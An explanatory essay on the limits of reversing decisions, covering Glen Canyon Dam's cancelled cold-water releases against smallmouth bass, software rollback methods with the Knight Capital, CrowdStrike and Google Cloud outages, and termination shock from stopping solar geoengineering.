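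Monitoring will probably get harder to pay for. According to the May minutes, the programme's budget was about $10.6 million after a cut of roughly 15%, with about four fifths going to the Geological Survey. Reclamation asked for 2027 plans with further cuts of 5% and 10%. The advisory group's budget committee wanted to protect the longest-running measurements, which makes sense because a gap in a record of sandbars can't be filled in later. Deeper cuts would also make it easier to justify cancelling the next flood by saying that nobody can monitor it.

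### Cold water against smallmouth bass

People introduced smallmouth bass to Lake Powell for sport fishing in the 1980s. The bass live in the warm water near the surface, so more pass through the turbines into the river as the lake falls. They eat native fish, including the humpback chub, a threatened species whose last stronghold is the Grand Canyon. Reclamation expects that if the bass become established below the dam, controlling them would be difficult, expensive and probably unsuccessful.

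Bass, a predator from the reservoir, need warm water to spawn. To hold them back, Reclamation can cool the river by mixing turbine water with colder water from the outlet tubes, a method it calls "cool mix". Both the bass and cold summer water are unnatural effects of the dam.

In 2024 Reclamation cooled the river as far as mile 61, measured from Lees Ferry, a boat landing about 15 miles below the dam. In 2025 it aimed to cool the river only as far as mile 30, to reduce the loss of power. Three days in a row with an average temperature above 60°F (15.5°C) at mile 30 would trigger the cold releases. The main releases ran from 12 August to 20 October, and Reclamation expected to send less than a quarter as much water around the turbines as in 2024.

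Scientists found no evidence of young bass in either year. The May minutes record five smallmouth bass caught in spring 2026 after more than 20 days of sampling, all at least 100 millimetres long. Officials say the cold water prevented spawning, according to KUER's *Feds say no Lake Powell cool water releases this year*, an Associated Press story.

They are probably right, since there is a clear biological reason why it should work, but two years without young bass is limited evidence. Crews were also removing fish, and in June 2025 they finished altering the −12 Mile Slough, a warm backwater where bass could have bred. The 2025 result is encouraging because the much smaller, cheaper release was apparently enough, but the work on the slough may have made that release look more effective than it was.

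For 2026, most of the planning team supported a third round, which would have cooled the river only as far as mile 15, again after three days above 15.5°C. Its median estimated cost was $24 million to $25 million, more than twice the annual budget of the whole adaptive management programme. That estimate comes from the same AI-produced minutes. The utilities quoted by the Associated Press said only "millions of dollars".

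The river rose above the temperature threshold and stayed there for more than a month. The water had reached about 69°F (21°C) when Reclamation announced in August that it would not release the cold water, citing "significant hydropower generation concerns under already strained system conditions". Low water had caused the strain, but cancelling the releases didn't save any water, because cool mix changes which outlet the water leaves through, not how much leaves over a month or a year.

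### Was Reclamation right to refuse?

The utilities had a serious case. The basin's snowpack in the winter of 2025–26 was the lowest on record, and by August Lake Powell was about 23% full. Each gallon generates less power when the lake is low, so the turbines were already producing less. Andy Colosimo, whose association represents about 155 buyers of federal hydropower from the river, called the refusal the right decision. Without the refusal, utilities would have had to buy electricity that was more expensive and less likely to be renewable, and they could have passed some of the cost on to customers.

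The money also comes from the Basin Fund, which the dams depend on. The federal power agency told the advisory group that replacement electricity for an experiment is a direct, unreimbursed cost to the fund. Some members of the public replied in May that the falling lake, not experiments, caused most of the lost power. They have a fair point about the cause of the shortage, but an extra $25 million is harder to find when revenue is already down.

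The argument for a release is that utilities can buy power elsewhere for a season, whereas an established bass population would probably be permanent. Suppose, for illustration, that a release costs $25 million and lowers the chance of the bass becoming established by 10 percentage points. Deciding to save the $25 million then assumes that preventing an established population is worth less than $250 million. Nobody has a reliable figure for either the change in risk or the value of the chub.

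This argument's weakness is that one release helps for only one summer. Reclamation would have to pay again each warm year until it could keep bass out of the turbines. It has been studying nets, electric barriers and a thermal curtain, which would let the turbines take in cooler water. The advisory group has tracked plans for such barriers since 2022, and in August 2026 a contractor had just received money to design and model the curtain. The slow progress strengthens the short-run case for cool mix, since nothing else is ready to cool the river, but it also leaves the cost with no clear end date.

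Reclamation promised to remove more bass, alter more backwaters and work on permanent barriers. Matt Rice of the conservation group American Rivers said that cool mix was the most effective method available and that he hoped the refusal was "not a death sentence" for the chub. Trout anglers had also asked for cold water, because the heat threatened the fishery at Lees Ferry.

Tribes have interests in the river that power prices and fish counts don't measure. In February 2026, tribal representatives described water to the advisory group as life, and the canyon as a teacher and a source of collective memory, according to a Bureau of Reclamation meeting summary (2026). In May, the group heard that partner tribes support high flows because the sand they deposit helps sustain cultural sites and landscapes. The lack of floods therefore harms these places even in years when the fish do well.

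Walton (2026) reports in *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump administration privileges hydropower over ecosystems* that the canyon's ecology was not a priority in the year's decisions. In 2019, during Trump's first term, an assistant secretary had already encouraged the programme to look for ways to increase the value of the dam's hydropower.

### Should the trigger be binding?

In November 2026 the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, gave the government 60 days' notice that it intended to sue. The group argues in *Lawsuit Launched to Protect Threatened Fish in Grand Canyon* (2026) that the agencies are violating the Endangered Species Act by relying on voluntary and uncertain measures. Taylor McKinnon, its south-west director, said in KJZZ's *Environmental group moves to sue feds over Colorado River fish protections* (2026) that "there should be a hard trigger".

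The plan for the delta smelt failed in court in 2007 on similar grounds, because crossing its numerical limits led only to a meeting. Reclamation's temperature trigger is just as precise and just as weak, because it only sets when officials may recommend a release. In 2026 it worked as written. The temperature readings were clear and the planning team favoured acting, but the department could still refuse.

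A rule with no exceptions would cause problems if officials needed every turbine during a heatwave or the outlet tubes were out of service. By August 2025 Reclamation was relining the tubes and had interim rules for using them (International Boundary and Water Commission, 2025). A better rule would require the release unless a stated condition applied, such as a defined shortage of power or damage to the tubes. Officials could refuse only by showing that the condition had been met.

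It would also help if Reclamation set aside money for cool mix before the summer. A low lake both warms the river and cuts power production, so under the present arrangement Reclamation has to find $25 million when power revenue is falling, which is also when the fish most need cooler water.

### The operating plan after 2026

The existing rules for sharing water between Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the next large reservoir downstream, cover operations through 2026. The seven states failed to agree on a long-term replacement. On 21 August 2026, the Interior Secretary signed guidelines for 2027 and 2028 and a broader ten-year framework (U.S. Department of the Interior, *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, 2026).

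The framework allows the dam to release anywhere from 5 million to 12 million acre-feet a year, according to Central Arizona Project's *ARC Meeting #14* (2026), a presentation from a large water supplier. That is an average flow of about 6,900 to 16,600 cubic feet a second. Sustained high releases wash out sand faster than the Paria can replace it. Low releases leave more sand in the river, but the water moves slowly and warms up, and less of it is available for a flood.

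Topping and colleagues find that sandbars do best when managers avoid months of high releases and keep the lake high enough to run floods. The U.S. Geological Survey modelled sand, sandbars and flood frequency under the proposed options so officials could compare them before choosing (*Modeled sand transport, sandbar volumes, and reservoir operations for the Colorado River*, 2026).

If forecasts show Lake Powell falling below 3,500 feet above sea level, the framework calls for consultation about further action. The lake stood at about 3,526 feet in May 2026 and fell to a record low that August. To keep it from dropping too far, Reclamation is releasing between 660,000 and 1 million acre-feet of extra water from Flaming Gorge, an upstream reservoir, through April 2027, according to KSL's *More water being released from Flaming Gorge to help Lake Powell*. Utah officials want that water replaced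 and don't want the arrangement to become permanent.

### Draining Lake Powell

The falling lake has also brought back a problem that the experiments don't address. If the water drops below the turbine intakes, the dam will generate no power, and all the water will have to leave through the outlet tubes, which have less than half the turbines' capacity. Below the tubes, at a level called dead pool, no water can get past the dam. Grist reports that at its record low the lake was less than 150 feet above that level.

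The Glen Canyon Institute, an environmental group, proposes to drain the lake through new tunnels near the riverbed, store the water in Lake Mead and leave the dam standing. This would cost less than demolition, and the hydropower that opponents of removal wanted to protect loses value as the lake falls. But the states would still have to agree, and the tunnels would have to be built first. The Center for Biological Diversity has sued in federal court in Nevada to make the government study whether to modify, bypass or decommission the dam, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Lawsuit seeks Glen Canyon Dam review to protect Colorado River fish*.

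There is now some evidence of what draining the lake could restore. The Los Angeles Times' *As Lake Powell shrinks, a lost canyon and natural wonder reemerge* (2026) describes cottonwoods, songbirds and beavers in side canyons that the reservoir covered for decades. In October a flash flood stripped about 15 feet of mud from the floor of one canyon. Eric Balken, who runs the Glen Canyon Institute, had expected that to take decades, though he wants the lake drained and so isn't a neutral observer. Draining the lake could also bring back something closer to the old spring floods downstream, but it would not remove the bass that have already reached the river.

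## Rolling back software, and what a rollback cannot undo

At Glen Canyon, three warm days in a row only allowed officials to consider releasing cold water, and in 2026 they decided against it. A company that runs a website can make its triggers binding by programming its servers to return to the previous version automatically whenever errors rise above a set level. Returning running software to an earlier version is called a rollback, and it can take minutes and cost very little. But it restores only the program. If the faulty version sent emails, charged customers or crashed their computers, those effects remain.

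### How engineers make a release reversible

To roll back software, engineers need an earlier version to return to, so they number each build (a complete packaged copy of the program) and keep the old builds unchanged. They should keep the old settings too, because they may not have tested an old build with new settings. Some companies also let customers choose a version. Customers of the security company CrowdStrike, for example, can run the newest version of its main program or stay one or two versions behind, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

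A company can also keep two sets of servers. One serves customers while engineers install and test the new version on the other. They then redirect traffic to the new version, and if it fails, they redirect traffic back. Switching back can take seconds because the old version is still running, but the company pays for twice as many servers in the meantime. The two sets usually share a database, so switching back doesn't undo what the new version wrote there.

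In a canary release, a small share of users gets the new version first. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the procedure the company adopted after a major outage. An update that passes canary testing goes to a series of larger groups, called rings. After each step, engineers wait to collect data on how the machines are running, and they roll the update back if they find a problem.

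Engineers can also put a feature flag in the code, a switch that turns one feature on or off without replacing the program. They install the new code everywhere with the flag off, then turn it on for staff, then for one region at a time. Flags add risk because each one creates more combinations of settings to test. Google Cloud (2025) reported problems lasting 8 hours and 42 minutes on 19 May 2025 after a configuration change mistakenly disabled a flag.

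In an automatic rollback, monitoring software compares error rates on the new and old versions and restores the old one if the gap is too wide. A false alarm usually does no more than delay a release, so engineers can make the trigger sensitive. But the software only catches problems that affect what engineers have chosen to measure. If it tracks only error messages, for example, it may miss a bug that makes a shop charge everyone the wrong price.

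An invented shop shows how much a small first release can save. The shop takes 10,000 orders a minute, and its new version loses one order in five. Engineers notice and roll back after ten minutes. The number of lost orders is:

orders per minute × share of users on the new version × fault rate × minutes

- With 1% of users on the new version: 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 10 = 200
- With everyone on it: 10,000 × 1 × 0.2 × 10 = 20,000

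The engineers save 19,800 orders, but only because the fault is common enough to notice quickly. Suppose the new version loses only one order in 10,000. In ten minutes the 1% group places 1,000 orders, and there is about a 90% chance that none goes missing. The engineers would probably see nothing wrong and release the version to everyone. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one lost order, they would need about 30,000 orders from the small group, which would take five hours.

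### When old code can't read new data

A rollback can fail even if the old build is in perfect order. Suppose the shop stores each customer's name in one field, and the new version splits it into a given name and a family name. If engineers delete the old field when they release the new version, the old version will find no names after a rollback. They avoid this by changing the database in stages:

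1. Add the two new fields and leave the old one in place. The existing program ignores them.
2. Release a version that writes to both the old and new fields but still reads the old one.
3. Copy the existing names into the new fields and check that they match.
4. Release a version that reads the new fields but keeps writing to both.
5. When nobody expects to go back, stop writing to the old field, then delete it.

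Until stage 5, the old field stays up to date, so the engineers can return to the previous version. Keeping both fields takes extra work, and the two copies of the data might stop matching. Engineers may therefore be tempted to hurry to stage 5, when they lose the ability to go back.

Even this method can't preserve information that doesn't fit the old format. If the new version lets customers save several delivery addresses and the old one allows only one, a rollback will hide or lose the others.

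Deleted data is harder to recover. Engineers can restore it from a backup, but a copy made at midnight won't contain the orders customers placed the next morning. They can't reverse a leak at all. A company can cancel stolen passwords, but it can't make strangers give back medical records they have already copied.

### Sagas and the limits of compensation

Payments and bookings usually involve other companies' systems, which the shop cannot reverse by rolling back its own software. Engineers often handle them with a method that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in *Sagas* (1987) for long database tasks, which would otherwise keep other users waiting for hours. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* applies the method to tasks that run across several services.

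A saga divides a task into steps T1, T2, …, T*n*. Each step takes effect as soon as it finishes, and each one except the last has a compensating action, C1, C2 and so on. The task should then end in one of two ways:

- T1, T2, …, T*n*, if every step succeeds
- T1, …, T*j*, C*j*, …, C1, if the step after T*j* fails

For example, a travel site books a flight, reserves a hotel and then finds that no hire cars are left. It cancels the hotel and then the flight. The customer again has no trip, but may have lost money because the airline can keep part of the fare. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* warns that the cancellations can also fail. The site therefore has to record which ones have gone through, and design each so that repeating it does no harm. Otherwise a customer could get the same refund twice. Microsoft advises engineers to leave irreversible steps until the critical checks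 have passed. It also suggests asking the customer before cancelling everything, since somebody who can't get one hotel may be happy with another.

Compensation can also leave other people worse off. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a 1990 paper by Korth, Eliezer Levy and Abraham Silberschatz, gives the example of a flight with 100 seats.

| Event | Seats reserved | Requests refused so far |
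|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95 | 10 |
| A group of five books | 100 | 10 |
| A group of three asks for seats and is refused | 100 | 11 |
| The group of five cancels | 95 | 11 |
| What would have happened without the group of five | 98 | 10 |

The cancellation works, and the five get their money back. But the three people who wanted to fly have gone elsewhere, and the airline has three more empty seats than if the first group had never booked.

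Korth and his co-authors call compensation sound if the database ends up as it would have been without the original action. They show that it is sound when the compensating action and everything other users did in between would give the same result in either order. Adding £20 to an account and later subtracting it passes this test if everyone else only makes deposits, because the total doesn't depend on the order. The flight booking fails because the answer to the group of three depends on how many seats are taken when they ask. A waiting list would help, because the cancellation could then give them the seats, unless they had already bought tickets elsewhere. Korth and his co-authors set aside actions such as dispensing cash or firing a missile, which nobody can reverse by changing a database.

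### Knight Capital: a rollback that spread the fault

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million as a result. The Securities and Exchange Commission describes the incident in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

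Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that morning. The code reused a flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never removed it from its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete, and didn't test whether the function still worked.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed the last of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Installing the code in stages probably couldn't have revealed the mistake, because customers had no reason to send the orders that used the flag until the exchange's programme started. On the morning it started, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened. These emails could have warned staff, but Knight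 hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Staff looked for the fault while the system was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven working servers. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too.

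Removing the newest code is normally a sensible first move. It failed at Knight because the staff restored the old program while orders still carried the flag, which no orders had done before the new code was installed. They could have made the rollback safe by clearing the flag first or by disconnecting the system from the market, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

Knight had something like a trigger, a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were building up, but it hadn't connected that limit to anything that would stop the orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a screen that didn't show the limits. By the time the orders stopped, Knight held unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short.

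Those trades were with other firms, so fixing the software couldn't cancel them. They had also moved prices, so some other investors got worse prices than they would have and others got better ones. In 37 stocks, the price shifted by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

### CrowdStrike: 78 minutes to withdraw, days to repair

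CrowdStrike makes software that monitors its customers' computers for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows machines an update that crashed them, and it withdrew the update at 05:27. By then the update had affected about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of Windows machines, but many of those affected belonged to businesses that run critical services.

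The update made the program try to read a 21st value from a list that held only 20. The mismatch had existed since February. Four earlier updates of the same kind had caused no trouble because they accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never read it.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the main program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. But the July update was configuration data, which skipped those stages and bypassed the setting that let customers stay a version or two behind.

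CrowdStrike's rollback stopped the update from reaching more machines. But part of the program starts early when Windows loads, and many machines that already had the update kept crashing before they could download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave a workaround for these machines. According to GeekWire, somebody had to start each one in safe mode, a basic version of Windows, and delete the faulty file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that this meant going from computer to computer unless an organisation's administrators could automate the job.

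The 8.5 million figure covers every affected device, so the number that people repaired by hand may be lower. But the pace of recovery shows that much work remained after the rollback. Five days later, just over 97% of the usual number of Windows machines were connected to CrowdStrike, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). It took ten days to reach about 99%, which is within normal weekly variation.

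If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those machines first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. That would still have been a serious incident, because a canary release limits how many machines crash but doesn't make each one easier to repair.

CrowdStrike skipped the stages because it designed this kind of update to respond quickly to new attacks, and customers who wait for a staged release are unprotected in the meantime. That is a strong argument when an attack is spreading, but it is weak here because the July update was meant to collect data on possible new techniques. A delay of a few hours would probably have done customers little harm. CrowdStrike has since added staged releases for these updates and given customers more control over when they receive them.

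### Google Cloud: a fast switch and a slow recovery

On 12 June 2025 a fault in Google Cloud, which rents computing to other businesses, disrupted services around the world. Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reproduced Google's incident report in full in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

The fault was in the system that checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's limits. On 29 May, Google had added a new kind of check and released the code one region at a time. The faulty part did not run during the release, because only a change to the stored rules would trigger it. Two weeks later, somebody mistakenly entered a rule with blank fields. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds, and the new code crashed wherever it read the blanks. Like CrowdStrike, Google had released the code in stages but sent the data everywhere at once.

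Google had not put the check behind a feature flag, but engineers had built a "red button" to turn it off. They found the cause within 10 minutes of the start of the incident, had the button ready after about 25, and finished applying it everywhere within 40. The smaller regions began to recover first.

Turning off the check caused a second problem in some larger regions, where the crashed servers restarted together and overloaded the database they all requested data from. Engineers normally prevent this by making each server wait for a random time before trying again, and for longer after each failed attempt, but Google hadn't done so here. Its engineers had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to other databases. One region, in Iowa, took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully.

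Google claims in its report that a feature flag would have led engineers to catch the fault during testing. But the region-by-region release missed the fault because nobody tested a rule with blank fields, and testing with a flag would have missed it too unless somebody ran that test. Without that test, Google might have turned the flag on everywhere in the two weeks before the outage. A limit on how fast new rules spread looks like a better safeguard, and Google promised that as well.

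The outage also disabled the website where Google reports outages, so the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. Anyone who relies on a trigger should keep the monitoring separate from the system it covers.

### Does practice keep a rollback working?

Many engineers recommend releasing small changes often. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault. A release with 100 changes has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and rolling it back removes all the good changes as well. A release with ten changes has a chance of about 10%, and engineers have only ten changes to check for the fault. The total number of faults should be about the same either way, but each rollback removes fewer good changes, so engineers have less reason to put it off. The previous version is also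 likely to be days old instead of months old, so it is more likely to work with the current data.

Frequent releases don't test the rollback, though. CrowdStrike's review lists the success of earlier updates among the reasons the company trusted the faulty one. The company's planned improvements include testing how to roll such updates back. A useful rehearsal would have included a computer that had already crashed, because the step that failed in July was getting the correction onto crashed computers.

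Knight's case is the clearest evidence that a function can break while it is unused. Power Peg had worked before 2003, but a change in 2005 broke it and nobody noticed. An old build that nobody has run for years could fail the same way when engineers try to roll back to it.

Rehearsals can be risky too. In October 2011 Knight tested its disaster recovery plans over a weekend. When the market opened on Monday, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

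Even for an experienced operator, a rollback may not restore service immediately. Google Cloud (2026) describes an ordinary rollback on 27 February 2026, after a configuration change to a safety filter for its Gemini AI models caused errors. An automatic alert reached engineers 17 minutes after the errors began. They restored the earlier settings and added capacity, but full service took another hour and 41 minutes to return.

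These reports show how rollbacks fail, but we can't use them to measure how much practice helps, because companies publish them mainly when something has gone badly wrong. A fair test would compare teams that rehearse with similar teams that don't. It would also have to separate the effect of practice from the effect of skill, since skilled engineers may both release more often and recover faster.

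## Solar geoengineering: why stopping is not undoing

Solar geoengineering is a proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight into space. Most research concerns stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would spray reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere. Greenhouse gases would keep building up while a large programme ran, so governments that shut it down would not get back the climate they had when it began. This differs from a software rollback, which returns engineers to a version that worked.

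Volcanoes sometimes cool the planet naturally. Mount Pinatubo put about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991, and the planet cooled by about 0.5°C over the next two years, according to *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic study of the technology. The cooling ended after the particles fell out of the stratosphere.

### Particles that fall and carbon dioxide that stays

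Aircraft would have to keep replacing the particles. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, calculate that about 92% of the particles would remain a month after the last flight, and about half after eight months. Carbon dioxide lasts far longer. Millar, Nicholls and colleagues (2017), in *A modified impulse-response representation of the global near-surface air temperature*, report that in climate models, about 40% of the peak increase from a large pulse of carbon dioxide remains after a century and about 25% after a thousand years.

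While the flights continue, the carbon dioxide they offset causes little visible warming. *The Geoengineering Put* calls this hidden warming "ecological debt", the gap between the actual temperature and what it would be without geoengineering. The debt grows if emissions continue. *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone, ultraviolet radiation*, from a UN Environment Programme panel, describes a scenario in which emissions stay high and operators have to inject more and more to hold warming at 1.5°C. Such a programme would become harder to stop each year.

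If the flights stopped, the warming they had masked would appear. Parker and Irvine define termination shock as a rapid and substantial rise in global temperatures after solar geoengineering ends. It would happen only if the flights had been masking a large amount of warming, stopped suddenly, and did not resume for many months or longer.

### How much warming a sudden stop would release

Radiative forcing is a change in the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. *Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection on Renewable Energy Systems* (2025) cites an estimate that 20 million tonnes of material, renewed yearly, would offset 2.5 watts per square metre. Suppose a programme is offsetting 2 watts per square metre when it stops.

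Millar and colleagues use a simple model in which the temperature responds on two timescales. The upper ocean adjusts within a few years and the deep ocean takes centuries. With their standard settings, the extra warming *t* years after a forcing *F* appears is:

*F* × [0.41 × (1 − e^(−*t*/4.1)) + 0.33 × (1 − e^(−*t*/239))]

For 2 watts and ten years:

- Fast part: 2 × 0.41 × (1 − e^(−10/4.1)) = 0.82 × 0.913 = 0.75°C
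- Slow part: 2 × 0.33 × (1 − e^(−10/239)) = 0.66 × 0.041 = 0.03°C

Warming in the first decade totals about 0.78°C, just over half of the eventual 1.48°C. This assumes the particles vanish at once. If they fade over about a year, as Parker and Irvine expect, the ten-year figure is about 0.75°C.

For comparison, Parker and Irvine put the observed warming between 1997–2006 and 2007–2016 at about 0.1°C, which they consider low for recent times. A fairer comparison may be the peak warming rate they give for a future with very high emissions, around 0.5°C a decade. Warming after the stop would be even faster than that, and any warming from new emissions would add to it.

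The table uses the same formula to show how much a slower exit helps. It gives the extra warming during the ten years of fastest warming, assuming operators reduce the cooling evenly.

| How the cooling ends | 0.5 watts hidden | 2 watts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.19°C | 0.78°C |
| Over 5 years | 0.18°C | 0.72°C |
| Over 10 years | 0.16°C | 0.62°C |
| Over 50 years | 0.05°C | 0.19°C |

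Phasing out solar geoengineering over five years is little better than stopping at once, because the upper ocean takes about five years to respond anyway. *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention* (2026) models a five-year phase-out starting in 2050, 2060 or 2070, and reasonably calls it a rapid cessation. Parker and Irvine suggest allowing 50 years for each degree of cooling, to keep the extra warming to about 0.2°C a decade. They also estimate that operators could stop up to about 0.4°C of cooling at once without exceeding that rate.

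### What the climate models found

The best-known test of a sudden stop is *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management (termination effect)* (Jones, Haywood and colleagues, 2013), which compared 11 climate models. In each, carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year while the modellers dimmed the sun just enough to offset it. After 50 years they restored the sun to full strength and ran the models for another 20.

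At year 50, the models averaged 0.12°C warmer than before industrialisation, compared with 1.33°C in the runs without dimming. Once the dimming stopped, every model showed rapid warming. Over the first decade, the average warming rate was 4.1 times that in the runs without dimming, with individual models ranging from 2.4 to 7.0 times. Global rainfall also rose quickly and Arctic sea ice shrank, but results for plant growth differed between models.

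Jones and colleagues stress that this is an idealised experiment and not a forecast. It brightens the sun overnight, which gives a slightly sharper shock than particles sinking over months. But all 11 models show the same direction and roughly the same speed of change, so the basic physics is hard to dispute.

A volcanic eruption is a small natural version of the same test. *Major volcanic eruptions episodically disrupted the continuity of polar warming* finds that Arctic warming rebounded quickly once Pinatubo's particles had gone. But Pinatubo masked the warming from only a couple of years of emissions, so it is better evidence of how fast the cooling disappears than of the damage after decades of masking.

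Much of that damage would come from the speed of warming. Ecologists modelled a programme that injects 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year from 2020 and stops abruptly in 2070. To stay in a suitable climate during the decade after the stop, species would have to move at a median speed on land of 10.4 kilometres a year. *Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, a commentary by one of the researchers, reports that species would have to shift almost three times as fast as under warming without geoengineering, which would probably drive many to extinction. The commentary adds that the study is not an argument against every scheme, since cooling could help some ecosystems that heat threatens.

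A short interruption would do much less harm. *What Is Termination Shock?*, a page on the solar geoengineering information site SRM360, cites a study in which a large programme stopped for one year. The programme lost about 20% of its cooling, then recovered without a rapid rise in temperature. The two-timescale formula also shows warming building slowly. If the particles were offsetting 2 watts per square metre and faded over a year, the extra warming would be only about 0.02°C after six months and 0.07°C after a year.

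### The cut in ship sulphur

In 2020, international rules sharply cut the sulphur in ship fuel. Sulphur from ships polluted the air, but its particles also reflected sunlight and brightened clouds, so the rules removed some accidental cooling without a gradual phase-out.

New Consensus' wiki page *maritime SAI and termination shock* describes the cut in ship pollution as effectively a termination shock. It puts the added forcing at 0.2 to 0.27 watts per square metre and reports that the cut may explain 80% of the heat the planet has taken up since 2020. Scientists disagree about how much of the recent warming the cut caused, partly because the effect of ship pollution on clouds is hard to separate from ordinary changes in the weather.

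Even if the wiki's forcing figures are right, the two-timescale formula gives only about 0.07°C to 0.09°C of warming by late 2026. That matters for the climate, but it is well below the few tenths of a degree per decade that Parker and Irvine would call a "shock". The 80% claim is about heat entering the whole planet, most of which goes into the ocean, so it doesn't mean ships caused 80% of the rise in air temperature.

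The wiki also compares ships to stratospheric injection, but ships release sulphur near the surface, where particles last only days. The episode is closer to ending marine cloud brightening, a separate proposal to spray sea salt into low clouds from vessels. It partly shows what happens when people remove reflective pollution, but it is too small and too disputed to show what stopping a large geoengineering programme would do.

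### The case for a spare fleet

Parker and Irvine argue that termination shock, though dangerous, is much less likely than most people assume, because operators would have months to restart and strong reasons to do so.

A large solar geoengineering programme would need hundreds of aircraft, probably at many airfields, so terrorists would struggle to disable most of them. A cyberattack might stop the whole system at once, but even then, any country with spare aircraft and material could take over before temperatures rose much.

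A wider disaster might leave nobody able to pay. Parker and Irvine assume that a very large programme costs $50 billion to set up and $12.5 billion a year to run. World output would have to fall by more than 90% before even the set-up cost exceeded 1% of the remaining output of the 20 largest economies. The Second World War, by comparison, cut Europe's output by 21%. They accept that a nuclear war or an extreme pandemic could still end the flights, and that rapid warming would then hit people who were already struggling to survive.

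Governments might also choose to stop. Parker and Irvine expect that even opponents would prefer to end the programme gradually, just as people who opposed a nuclear power station would want it decommissioned rather than left to melt down. If several countries could run the programme, one hostile government couldn't end it alone.

They admit that protecting the programme against attacks and changes of government has a drawback. Countries with legitimate objections, such as those that suffered droughts or other harm from the programme, might also be unable to stop it, especially if they were poor.

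### War, politics and decades of upkeep

The political theorist McKinnon, in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, replies that none of this is simple, because states and companies would have to cooperate for decades, and possibly centuries. Spreading the work around the world might not help if each country supplied a different part. If only China made the aircraft and only Canada ran the monitoring, a disaster in either country could halt the whole program. Keeping backups for every part in other countries would at least double the cost and require still more trust.

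If each major power kept a complete system of its own instead, McKinnon expects an arms race. Whoever flew the replacement aircraft would control the world's temperature, so a government with a spare fleet might gain by sabotaging the main one. This is possible, but the saboteur would also suffer if its own fleet failed or a rival attacked it. Her point about cost is stronger. Parker and Irvine show that states could afford to restart, but states could also have afforded to do more about climate change than they have.

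The programme could also end without anybody wanting a shock. *Potential for perceived failure of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment* points out that a programme could stabilise the global average while natural variation kept some regions warming for years. People judge the climate largely by what happens where they live, so voters could decide the programme had failed and elect a government that promised to stop it, without believing they were giving up any cooling.

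A hostile state might also try to remove the particles. Jones, Haywood and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy assessment of Stratospheric Aerosol Scrubbing as a Counter Climate Intervention strategy*, modelled a rival that sprays calcite, a chalk-like mineral, to make the particles grow and fall out faster. In their model, spraying 6 million tonnes of calcite a year against 12 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide cut the cooling from 3.3 to 2.3 watts per square metre. By Millar and colleagues' formula, losing that 1 watt per square metre would cause about 0.4°C of warming in a decade.

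The result only partly weakens the claim that nobody could end the programme alone. In the simulations, the rival removed less than a third of the cooling, and it would need a large fleet of its own. Calcite particles of the wrong size even thickened the reflective layer. The model also left out effects on ozone, and the researchers call their simulations preliminary.

Parker and Irvine are convincing about accidents and local attacks, because a few months gives someone else time to step in. They are less so about a conflict between the countries that own the fleets, because a war that stops the main programme could also stop the backup. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of that happening over a century.

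### An exit that takes decades

A spare fleet lets operators restart after a breakdown, but a government that wants to stop for good has to reduce the flights gradually over decades. If yearly spending started at Parker and Irvine's $12.5 billion and fell evenly to zero over 50 years, this phase-out would cost about $310 billion, plus the cost of the spare fleet.

This reverses the usual advice about defaults. If permission to hunt ducks expires each year, the ducks are protected when officials do nothing. A geoengineering permit that expired the same way could cause sudden warming. A safer rule would make a slow reduction the default and require a new decision to speed up or halt that reduction. The schedule, the money and the authority to restart would all have to exist before the programme offset much warming, since people already arguing about whether to stop may not agree on how to do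 it.

The spare aircraft would also need regular flights. At Stocamine, the retrieval equipment wore out while the storage was still officially reversible under its permit, and a fleet left unused for 30 years could fail in the same way.

Even a perfect phase-out only spreads the warming over more time, which gives people and wildlife longer to adapt. Ending the programme without that warming would require removing the excess carbon dioxide. Parker and Irvine cite an earlier proposal that nobody should start geoengineering without an exit plan for carbon removal on a very large scale, and that the cost of this removal should be counted as part of the cost of geoengineering.

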